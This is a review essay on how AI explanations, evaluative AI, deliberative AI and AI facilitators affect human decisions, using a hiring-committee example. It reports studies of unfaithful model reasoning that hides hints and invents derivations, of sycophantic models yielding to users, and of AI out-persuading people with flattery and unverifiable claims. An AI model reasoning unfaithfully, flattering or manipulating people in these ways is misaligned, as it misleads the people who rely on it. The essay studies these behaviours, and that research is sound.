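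Bansal and colleagues therefore tested an AI that was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 participants to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI scored 84%, and people who saw its answer and confidence scored 89%. People who also saw a justification of the answer scored 88%. No explanation, even one written by a person, significantly improved accuracy over showing the answer and confidence alone in any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, justifications made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

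So the argument's conclusion often fails, and the premises are the place to look for the reason.

### Is the explanation faithful?

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the output. Current language models often write out their reasoning before answering, but *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on reasoning in language models, collects substantial evidence that this written reasoning is often unfaithful. In one experiment, changing the order of multiple-choice options changed the models' answers, but their written reasoning gave other, logical-sounding reasons. In another, researchers put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, and models often invented a derivation of it without mentioning the hint.

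Those experiments set traps for the models, but Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found the same problem with ordinary questions. They asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Sometimes a model answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time. Their preliminary evidence points to a bias towards "yes" or "no" that doesn't appear in the arguments. A hiring committee could run a similar test by asking an AI whether candidate A is better than candidate B and, in a separate session, whether B is better than A. If the AI says yes both times, the committee should give little weight to either set of reasons.

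Sometimes the explanation comes from a different system than the one that made the recommendation. Developers now use language models to turn technical output, such as scores for how much each feature mattered, into readable prose. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025) argues that such prose can make a prediction sound more plausible without making it more transparent. The paper cites a loan-approval experiment with 306 people, in which a conversational explainer based on a language model increased people's trust in the AI even when its predictions were wrong.

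People are also poor judges of which explanations are faithful. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes to 83% of the justifications that a different model had written afterwards, but to only 56.5% of the reasoning that the answering model had produced.

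### Can people check it?

That experiment was mainly meant to test how explanations affect people who can't work out the answer themselves. The participants had finished high school, and the problems came from an entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong. Each of the five groups of 25 saw a different kind of explanation.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
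| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The justification and the full reasoning made people accept more right answers, but not reject more wrong ones. People over-relied on the AI least when they saw arguments on both sides. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this format really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but the evidence for that is thin. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the drop in over-reliance from 54.2% to 46.9% amounts to about seven judgments and could easily be chance. With the summaries, people also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but the changes were smaller.

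*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a much better result on LSAT questions. When people saw only the AI's answer, they accepted 62.5% of its right answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. With explanations from a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, and overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. These percentages are consistent with the AI being right on 60% of the questions. If so, people did worse than the AI alone when they saw only its answers, and clearly better when they also saw explanations.

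One likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. A reader can check each step of an explanation against the passage, but someone who doesn't know the physics has nothing to check a derivation against. The quality or detail of the explanation probably matters too. Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions but found no benefit from explanations that were at most two sentences long and came from a person. In the 2026 experiment, expert explanations also helped less than the language model's (55.5% accuracy).

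The book-review results in Bansal and colleagues' study also suggest that people need to understand the task somewhat independently. Justifications improved accuracy by five points on the reviews the AI got wrong, and most people could get most of those reviews right on their own.

### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats over-reliance as the result of a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer, or of doing the task themselves, against accepting the answer, which is easier but risks error.

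A simplified version of the trade-off shows how it works. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong answer, *c* the cost of checking and *d* the chance that a check catches an error. Assume that an error costs nothing once someone catches it. Then:

Expected cost of accepting the answer = *pL*

Expected cost of checking first = *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*

Checking an AI's recommendation is worthwhile when the effort required, *c*, is less than *pdL*, where *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check catches the error, and *L* is the loss if the error goes uncaught. Suppose the AI picks the wrong candidate 20% of the time and a bad hire wastes 50 hours of a hiring committee's time. A check that catches every error is worth up to 10 hours, while one that catches 30% of errors is worth up to 3. An explanation can therefore reduce over-reliance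 by making checks quicker or errors easier to see.

Many earlier experiments used explanations that did neither. Reading an AI's argument about a passage takes about as much effort as reading the passage, and checking its calorie estimates for each ingredient is about as hard as estimating the whole meal. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore used mazes, where they could vary the effort required. Participants had to say which of four exits was the real one, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The AI explained its answer by highlighting a path, which went through a wall when the answer was wrong.

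In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no difference to over-reliance in small or medium mazes, although the researchers had expected a benefit in the medium ones. It did reduce over-reliance in the largest mazes, where checking an answer given without an explanation meant searching a 50-by-50 grid. In later studies in the series, which had 731 participants in all, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to follow, and it also fell when people earned more for right answers.

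The mazes show that explanations can work as intended, but mazes are an unusually favourable case because a line through a wall is an obvious error. Few hiring decisions have an equivalent. The closest would be a specific claim with its source attached, such as a sentence about B's management record linked to the relevant page of the reference. A vaguer claim, such as "B has strong leadership potential", would take the committee hours to check, if they could check it at all.

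### Do people check?

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) suggests that people pay less attention to an explanation when the answer comes with it. In the experiments, participants chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. They answered a question on each concept, like the fact that avocados are high in fat, before getting any help, with help and afterwards. The last question tested whether they had learned from the explanation.

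People who saw both a recommendation and an explanation did better on the question they had help with, but learned no more than people who were told only "correct" or "not quite". The same happened when people had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. People who saw only the explanation did better on the assisted question and also learned more. A repeat of the experiment produced both results again.

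Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who get an answer can act on it without thinking about the reasons, while people who get only the reasons have to work out the answer themselves. This seems right, but the simulated AI never made a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether explanations alone help people catch mistakes. The explanations were also close to recommendations. Someone who reads that avocados are high in fat, and sees avocado in one of the two meals, can easily infer the AI's answer.

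People can miss errors in an AI's reasoning even when asked directly to look for them. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture and description of a social situation, along with an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and its reasoning. The researchers had planted a flaw in most of the reasoning, and asked whether it contained a factual or logical error. People reported an error in 69% of cases with a contradiction, 66% with an invented detail and 39% with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of cases where the reasoning was sound, so the real detection rates are somewhat lower. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the models' unaltered reasoning.

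A confident tone made people less likely to report a flaw. People who agreed with the verdict were also less likely to report one. Agreement could have made them careless, but it is equally possible that noticing a flaw turned people against the verdict, since they answered the question about errors before saying whether they agreed.

### Evaluative AI: evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that explaining recommendations better won't solve these problems, because the recommendations themselves cause them. A recommendation fixes people's attention on one option and takes away their control over which options to examine. He illustrates this with two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and then why. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, and does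 the same for any alternative you raise. When Miller described them in a talk, only three of more than a hundred listeners preferred Bluster.

He calls the second approach *evaluative AI*. The system may first narrow the options to a manageable set. The person then picks one to examine, sees the evidence for and against it, and can ask to compare it with any other option. In his example of skin lesions, the software highlights three of seven possible diagnoses, and the doctor makes the final decision. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the software lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent colour change as evidence against.

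The first premise now requires the evidence to be accurate and reasonably complete, but not to reveal how the AI would have chosen. People still have to read the evidence, and Miller accepts that they may ignore it as they have ignored explanations. He also expects the approach to take more effort. He recommends it for fairly important, infrequent decisions where the person is accountable and has time to explore, which would include hiring a manager. He reserves AI recommendations for decisions made at scale, which would include sorting ten thousand support tickets.

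Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea in experiments. Their system uses "weight of evidence", which measures how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis:

Weight of evidence = log(probability of the fact if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the fact if it is false)

If strong references are twice as common among good hires as among bad ones, B's strong references count in her favour by log 2. A fact that is more common among bad hires has a negative weight. Participants who worked with this evidence made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than participants who got recommendations, though under-reliance rose slightly.

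Withholding the recommendation doesn't make the AI neutral. If the facts are independent, a reader can work out which option the model rates most likely by adding up the weights and allowing for how likely each option was to begin with. Narrowing seven diagnoses to three also recommends against the other four. A person or program still has to choose which evidence to display.

### Choosing which reasons to show

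*From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much that choice can matter. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. A simple model gave its prediction, and GPT-4 wrote a comment on each feature, such as age or occupation. Showing participants all the comments at once, or one at a time in random order, had no significant effect on their accuracy or their reliance on the model.

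The researchers then wrote an algorithm to choose the comments:

1. It estimates what the person would decide alone and combines this with the model's prediction to get a "target" decision, which is usually more accurate than either.
2. Using data on how earlier participants reacted, it estimates how much each comment would raise the chance that the person picks the target.
3. It shows the most useful comment, notes whether the person agrees with it, and repeats the process until no remaining comment would help.

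The immediate value of a comment is log(chance of picking the target after reading it ÷ chance before). A comment that would raise the chance from 40% to 60% scores log 1.5. The algorithm also accounts for the comments it could show later.

With this selection, over-reliance was significantly lower than with every other way of showing the comments, and lower than with no comments. Accuracy rose in most of the comparisons, and people saw fewer comments. The algorithm did this mainly by selecting comments that supported or undermined the model's prediction, depending on the target. In the income task, 64% of the comments it showed supported the model's prediction when that prediction was the target, but only 11% did when the target was the opposite. The same person could have traits that pointed both ways, and the algorithm tended to show comments about a professional job or the private sector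 to support a prediction of high income, and comments about youth, divorce or limited education to undermine it.

The participants benefited because the target was usually right. The algorithm would work the same way with a target chosen for other reasons, and Li and colleagues warn that the algorithm could push judges towards harsher treatment of a particular group. If a recruiter set B as the target, the committee might read about B's references and A's unfamiliarity with the software, and never learn how few people B has managed. Every statement would be true, so checking them wouldn't help. The committee would have to notice what was missing, and missing steps were the flaw people caught least often in the test with planted errors.

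### Reasons where no answer is right

So far, explanations have been judged by whether they help people reach the right answer. But many personal decisions have no right answer, and people may want reasons for other purposes. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 121 participants and eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work.

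A questionnaire first measured what each participant valued. Three AI advisers then based their advice on the results. For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, the first adviser recommended going to the party because it would show the friend that she mattered. The second also recommended going, but because it would be good for the participant's reputation. The third advised staying at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

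When asked which adviser they would consult, 40% of participants chose the one that shared their reasons but not their decision, 31% chose the one that shared both, and 29% chose the one that shared only their decision. "Their decision" here means the option that their questionnaire answers favoured, which may differ from what they would have done. The preference may be because people wanted to hear the case for the other option in terms they cared about. The study measured only which adviser people chose, not whether the advice changed anyone's mind or led to better decisions.

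The preference disappeared when participants considered the same advisers for new tasks, without seeing what the advisers would say. Participants could now also refuse all three, and did so in 12% of cases when the adviser's job was to give advice, 27% when it was to draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it was to act on their behalf. The rates for advising and acting can be compared directly because both involved the same six situations, but the drafting tasks were different. The choices were hypothetical, and people may be more willing to hand over a task when it would save them time in real life.

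## The deliberator: an AI that argues and can change its view

If a member of the hiring committee thinks an explainer has given too much weight to C's two-year gap, she can ignore that part of the explanation, but the AI's assessment stays the same. She can argue the point with a deliberator, which may then change its assessment.

### What makes an AI a deliberator

An AI is a deliberator if it asks for the person's reasons, answers them and can revise its own view. Several other kinds of AI hold conversations that look similar. Suppose the AI rates C highly, and a committee member objects that the field changed its methods while C was away.

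| Kind of AI | What it does with the objection |
| --- | --- |
| Deliberator | Asks which methods changed, checks whether C has learned them since, and lowers its rating if she hasn't |
| Explainer that answers questions | Reports how much the gap counted in its rating, which stays the same |
| Persuader with a fixed goal | Looks for a better argument for C |
| Devil's advocate | Argues against the member, as it would have done if she had favoured C |
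| Flatterer | Agrees and lowers its rating, as it would have done for any objection |

One exchange may not be enough to distinguish a deliberator from a flatterer, since both could lower C's rating here. The committee would also have to try a bad argument, such as that C's surname is hard to spell. A deliberator should not change its rating in response.

It is harder to settle how easily the AI should change its view. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which tested language models as judges between two competing advocates, describes the same tension in law. A legal decision-maker should be open to compelling arguments without being too easily swayed, and hard legal questions have no agreed answer to check the decision against.

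Chatbots seem to change their positions easily. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave 266 people a controversial topic, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some people read a fixed statement, and others debated a chatbot that started with its own position. People's opinions barely moved, but the chatbots' positions shifted substantially towards theirs. Both shifts were larger when the chatbot had personal information about its partner. Personal stories were the most likely to move either side. A story can be good evidence, as when a parent describes a tracker failing, but an AI that changes its position after any sincere story isn't weighing arguments.

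In medicine, the harm from an AI deferring to users is easier to measure. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes simulated conversations in which clinicians defend their reasoning to a model. The researchers separated cases where the model had initially found the right diagnosis from cases where it had missed it, to see whether models acted more as a "safety net" or a "conformist". As the title indicates, clinicians' input pushed the models towards both accurate and harmful advice.

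### How Deliberative AI works

Ma and colleagues built a system with all three marks, called Deliberative AI, and described it in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, which they posted in 2024 and presented at a conference in 2025. They tried it on graduate admissions. Participants read an applicant's profile, with ten attributes such as grade point average (GPA), test scores and the strength of the recommendation letters, and predicted whether a US university would accept the applicant. Each case has four steps:

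1. **Opinions on each dimension.** The person moves a slider for each attribute to show how much it raises or lowers the applicant's chances. Only then does the AI show its own ratings. For GPA, the AI might show +13 percentage points where the person put −5.
2. **Comparison.** The screen shows the two sets of ratings side by side, and the AI points out the conflicts, which the researchers defined as gaps of 15 points. The 18-point gap on GPA would count.
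3. **Discussion.** The AI invites the person to justify their rating or question its own, and responds to what they write. The person can also bring up any other attribute.
4. **Update.** Both can change their ratings, and each change feeds into an overall chance of admission. The person then makes the final prediction.

Discussing attributes one at a time lets people accept part of the AI's case. For example, they can agree with the AI about the test scores but not about GPA, whereas they have to accept or reject a plain recommendation as a whole.

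The AI consists of two models. A simple linear model makes the prediction. The researchers trained it on 70 of 100 invented profiles, and it was right on 80% of the other 30. Its ratings come from SHAP, a standard method for dividing a prediction among its input features. A language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, handles the conversation.

Suppose a participant writes that any GPA above 3.5 is impressive for an engineer. The language model identifies the attributes (GPA and major) and the type of argument. Ordinary code then runs a query suited to that argument on the linear model or its training data, for example to find where this GPA ranks among engineers. The system adds the result to the language model's instructions, along with the linear model's prediction and its rating of GPA, and tells the language model to write a reply consistent with all three.

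The figures in the reply come from data, so the language model has less room to invent them. But many arguments have nothing to do with the data. In a pilot, 34% of participants' remarks drew on things like personal experience or beliefs, for example that the statement of purpose is the only place where applicants show who they are. The language model has to answer those without figures. In the main study, 15 of the 48 people who used the system complained that it relied too much on data and too little on logic, and 10 that it failed to consider human reasoning.

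The instruction to stay consistent also makes the language model defend the linear model's opinion, even against sound objections. The system behaves much like a persuader until an update changes that opinion, so whether it is really a deliberator depends on the update rule.

### The update rule

The AI's new rating of an attribute is a weighted average of its old rating and the person's:

New AI opinion = [(1 − *U*) × *O*(AI) + *S* × *O*(human)] ÷ (1 − *U* + *S*)

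*O*(AI) and *O*(human) are the AI's and the person's current ratings. *U* is the AI's uncertainty, from 0 (certain) to 1. *S* is the strength of the person's argument, also from 0 to 1. The language model scores the argument on nine criteria, including clarity, relevance, evidence and logic.

Rearranging the formula shows that the AI moves a share *S* ÷ (1 − *U* + *S*) of the way towards the person. This share is a weight of advice, with the AI as the one taking the advice. In the GPA example the two ratings are 18 points apart:

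| AI's uncertainty (*U*) | Strength of argument (*S*) | Share of the gap the AI moves | AI's new rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | One third | +7 |
| 0 | 1 | Half | +4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Half | +4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | Two thirds | +1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Half | +4 |
| 1 | Anything above 0 | All | −5 |

The values in the middle of the table look sensible, since better arguments move the AI further and a more confident AI moves less, but the extremes are odd. Any argument rated above zero, however weak, moves a completely uncertain AI all the way to the other person's view. Even a perfect argument moves a completely certain AI only halfway, so someone who proved that the GPA on file belonged to another applicant would still leave the AI at +4.

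The rule is also vulnerable to repetition, because it starts from the AI's current rating and doesn't check whether an argument is new. With *U* and *S* both at 0.5, the AI's rating falls from +13 to +4 after one round, and to −0.5 after a second round at the same strength. A participant could therefore move the AI almost all the way to their own view by repeating one mediocre argument, unless the language model gave it a lower score the second time.

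The score also measures how well someone argues, not whether they are right, so a fluent participant with a false claim about engineering degrees could move the AI further than a clumsy one with a true claim. Because the formula is an average, the AI can only move towards the person's view, whereas a human colleague who heard a terrible argument for −5 might become more confident in +13.

An update affects only the current applicant, because the linear model never changes. Five participants still thought the AI was learning from the discussion. Of the 48 participants, 11 felt it updated too much, and 13 were unsure why or how it updated. One wondered whether it had really changed its opinion because of what he said. Ma and colleagues also ask who should be responsible for the result if the AI starts with the right prediction and a person persuades it to make a wrong one.

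### What the study found

The study had 153 participants who had been admitted to a US graduate programme. One group used Deliberative AI. Another used an explaining AI, which showed its prediction and its rating of each attribute after participants had answered, but didn't discuss them. A third group worked alone. Everyone judged the same four applicants, whom the researchers had picked because they were hard for both people and the AI to judge. The AI was right about half the time.

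| Measure | Deliberative AI | Explaining AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final accuracy | 59.8% | 52.4% |
| Switch fraction | 23% | 51% |
| Over-reliance | 47% | 65% |
| Under-reliance | 32% | 29% |
| Median weight of advice | 0.085 | 0.538 |
| Median time per decision | 236 seconds | 33 seconds |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in under-reliance. People tended to be more accurate with Deliberative AI than when working alone, but not significantly. There is therefore solid evidence that people did better with Deliberative AI than with an explaining AI, but the explaining AI probably didn't help them.

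Ma and colleagues conclude that discussion led people to assess the AI's opinions case by case. A less favourable explanation is that people argued with a weak AI, lost trust in it and kept their own answers. They did report less trust in Deliberative AI (4.5 against 5.5 on a seven-point scale), and at least a quarter of them didn't move towards its predictions at all.

Some arithmetic helps separate the two explanations. In the pilot, people were right on about 50 to 55% of hard cases like these. Suppose they start at 55% and the AI is right 50% of the time. The share of cases where only the person is right is then 5 percentage points larger than the share where only the AI is right. Someone who switches at random in half of all disagreements loses 2.5 points of accuracy on average.

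Random switching at the explaining AI's switch fraction of 51% would give an accuracy of about 52.5%, almost exactly what that group scored. Random switching at Deliberative AI's 23% would give about 54%, but that group scored 59.8%. Following a weak AI less often would therefore account for only about 1.5 of the 7.4 points between the groups, and better judgement for the other 6 or so.

The 7.4-point gap could also be luck. Each group made only about 200 decisions, and the reported spread of scores implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 14 points. Even if judgement did improve, arguing with the AI may not have been the cause. Deliberative AI also made people rate ten attributes before they saw any advice, gave them statistics that the explaining AI didn't show, and kept them on each case for about four minutes. People working alone took 23 seconds, and no group worked alone for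 four minutes for comparison.

The result might also reverse with a better AI. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people started at 55%, switching to its answer at random in 23% of disagreements would raise their accuracy to 63%, and switching in 51% would raise it to 73%. Deliberation would then have to make people much better at recognising good advice to make up for their lower willingness to follow it. The researchers say they can't tell whether the benefits would persist with an accurate AI.

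### The objection that arguing is persuading

A deliberator has to argue, and current language models are very good at it. If people change their minds because the AI out-argues them, deliberation gives the AI more influence over the decision without improving anyone's thinking.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) measured persuasive skill in 18,978 conversations. In the first study, people rated a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further. In a later study, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional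 canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It wrote 294 words per reply against the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and only matched debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people largely couldn't tell which claims were accurate. This weakens the case that argument helps people think, because a false claim about candidate B would persuade a committee about as well as a true one. Most of the effect faded, from 12.9 points immediately afterwards to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but a hiring committee usually votes within days, long before then.

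*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion on reasoning questions, which had right answers, unlike most political opinions. Participants answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, no less than the 38% for the model that was always right. Conversations were also substantially more persuasive than a one-line hint, and flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion.

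So people didn't learn whom to trust from conversation alone. The hiring committee is like the group without feedback, because nobody can tell it the right answer before it votes.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports results that look more reassuring. The field experiment gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For one group, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in support for a specific proposal. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

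The hidden campaign failed partly because the chatbot mentioned basic income rarely and briefly. The subject came up in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. Even among people who received a persuasive message, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

A deliberator has neither handicap, because its job is to hold a long conversation about the exact question the person has to decide. The 21 points are therefore the more relevant figure. Knowing that the AI is arguing may not protect people much. Participants rated the open conversation as far more biased and more persuasive in intent than a neutral chat, but it still influenced them.

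### How far the reply succeeds

These experiments arguably tested persuaders. Unlike a persuader, a deliberator would change its view if the person were right, but these models were instructed to win and were not free to revise their positions. The results therefore show what a deliberator could do if someone gave it a fixed goal, and are weaker evidence of what an honest one does.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested how models affect people's opinions when they are not told to persuade. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most discussed policy proposals with the model as a "discussion partner", and the rest talked about travel. The study compared the resulting changes of opinion with those in earlier deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of citizens reads balanced material,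 questions experts and debates in small groups. Across 65 proposals, the models tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had.

This standard doesn't require deciding which opinions are correct, only agreeing that deliberative polls are a fair way to change people's minds. But similar shifts can have different causes, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. One result also differed, because the polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together and the conversations with AI didn't.

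An AI can also influence people without taking a side. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed dilemmas with an AI "thinking partner" that was instructed not to advocate values, recommend actions or settle the dilemma. The conversations still temporarily shifted people's value priorities towards a personal focus. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that participants moved towards the considerations that the AI raised. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), which used spoken conversation, every version of the AI shifted opinions relative to a control group. An AI that only asks the hiring committee about C's gap can therefore lead the committee to give the gap more weight.

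Hearing the other side may protect people better than neutrality does. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about little-known technologies before and after they saw an AI argue. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one defending the true statement and one the false. It did not change significantly after an exchange with a single AI defending one statement (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group started lower and so had more room to improve, but it also finished higher.

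These judges watched a debate rather than taking part in one, so the result applies only indirectly to a deliberator, but it suggests that a deliberator should argue against its own view as well as for it. Keeping its replies short as well would remove much of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found. Neither measure helps if the company behind the AI has secretly given it a fixed goal, because a skilled persuader can also ask for reasons and concede small points.

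### Newer tests and the cost of arguing

Several 2026 studies use newer models than GPT-3.5, but they test only parts of the deliberator role. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) asked 45 design students to improve a city's website for reporting problems like potholes. After a first draft, one group reviewed their work unaided. A second group read guidance on thinking through conflicts between the people affected. A third group got objections from an agent based on GPT-4.1, which raised them on behalf of those people and followed much the same guidance. The students could mark objections as useful or not before the agent produced more.

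Students generated and discarded more ideas with the agent than with the written guidance, but with either one they reconsidered more and made more improvements than with unaided review. Some of the benefit of a challenging AI may therefore come from good questions, which a committee could print on paper. The agent was closer to a devil's advocate than a deliberator, because it was meant to keep the conflict going. The study measured changes and self-reports, so it doesn't show whether the designs were better.

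In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians made a diagnosis and then reviewed the AI's suggestions, a setup in which the AI is closer to a recommender. Depending on the physician, they corrected 35% to 47% of their initial wrong diagnoses, but they sometimes abandoned correct ones. In *Beyond the Recommender* (2026), Liu, Manson and colleagues plan to compare an AI that challenges people with one that makes recommendations on managerial decisions. They expect the challenger to make people think through more information but also to increase their mental workload.

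The time and effort involved may limit how often people use a deliberator. Some users in *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026) resisted prompts that slowed them down or required a response. People who used Deliberative AI were less satisfied than people who worked alone. When Ma and colleagues tried eight or ten cases in a pilot, the session took more than an hour, and after three or four cases participants dragged the sliders without discussing anything. They recommend deliberation for difficult, high-stakes cases and advise against it for repetitive work such as content moderation. A committee choosing between three candidates could spend four minutes on each, or a whole afternoon, but a recruiter with two hundred applications could not.

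## AI in group decisions: facilitator, dissenter, mediator and member

Most of the experiments so far paired an AI with one person, but a group such as a hiring committee can go wrong in ways that one person can't.

The members may know different things. If one has spoken to B's last manager and another has seen C's recent work, the committee can use what they know only if they share it. Members may also differ in rank, so a junior member who doubts the chair's favourite keeps quiet. They may agree too early, because once two people have praised B, the third sees little point in reopening A's file. Finally, no single member makes the choice. A rule such as majority or unanimity turns their opinions into a decision, and an AI that helps a divided committee agree can change the outcome without adding any information about the candidates.

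### Four roles in a group

In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) sort group AI systems into those that moderate, facilitate, mediate and debate. The table below combines moderating and facilitating in one row because both manage the discussion. It adds a fourth row for AI that belongs to the group, which their list doesn't include.

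| Role | What the AI does in the hiring committee |
| --- | --- |
| Facilitator | Keeps a list of the facts mentioned so far and asks a quiet member what she knows about C |
| Dissenter | Makes the case for A when everyone is leaning towards B |
| Mediator | Drafts a description of the ideal candidate that every member can accept |
| Member | Has a seat on the committee, and perhaps a vote |

A facilitator can work without an opinion on the candidates. A member with a vote is a recommender whose recommendation counts towards the result.

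### The hidden profile

Psychologists have studied unshared information since the 1980s with the *hidden-profile task*, in which a group can find the best option only by combining facts that its members hold separately. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used a version about hiring a professor. Three candidates were rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, and participants knew that the right candidate was the one rated exceptional on the most attributes. All three members of a group saw the ratings for four attributes, such as publications. Each member also saw the ratings for two attributes that the others didn't see, such as teaching and mentorship.

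| Exceptional ratings visible to | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The three members together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Before the discussion, each member has reason to prefer a different candidate, and the facts they all share favour C. Sharing some of the private facts may not be enough. If Members 1 and 2 share everything and Member 3 says nothing, A and B tie. If Member 1 says nothing and the other two share everything, B and C tie and A comes last.

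Real groups tend to spend their time discussing what everybody already knows. Córdova and colleagues give three reasons: members lose track of the many attributes, quiet members don't speak up, and the group settles on an early favourite.

### A facilitator that raised agreement

Their facilitator had a message for each of these problems: a summary of the discussion, a nudge to a quiet member, and a devil's advocate's case for another candidate. It worked like this:

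1. The system checked the group's text chat every ten seconds for new messages.
2. When it found one, GPT-5 scored how helpful each kind of message would be at that moment, from 0 to 100.
3. If the best score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote that message, in fewer than 75 words.
4. If someone posted in the meantime, the system discarded the message and started again.

The experiment had 414 participants in 138 groups of three. A third of the groups had no facilitator, a third had one that posted to the whole group, and in the rest each member had a facilitator that wrote to them privately. After at least five minutes of discussion, each member voted. A group succeeded if all three members voted for A. The success rate was 32.6% without a facilitator and 56.5% with either kind.

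This is a large improvement, but what it consists of is less obvious. The paper reports how much more often facilitated groups voted unanimously as odds ratios, and only one set of counts fits them:

| | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimous for A | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for B or C | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Divided | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Share of unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

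Groups that agreed were right about two times in three, with or without the AI. The facilitator's main effect was to get far more groups to agree. Of the 14 or 15 additional unanimous groups, 11 chose candidate A, compared with about five if they had been guessing. But some of the 23 divided groups may already have had two votes for A, and a majority vote in those groups would have hired her without the AI's help.

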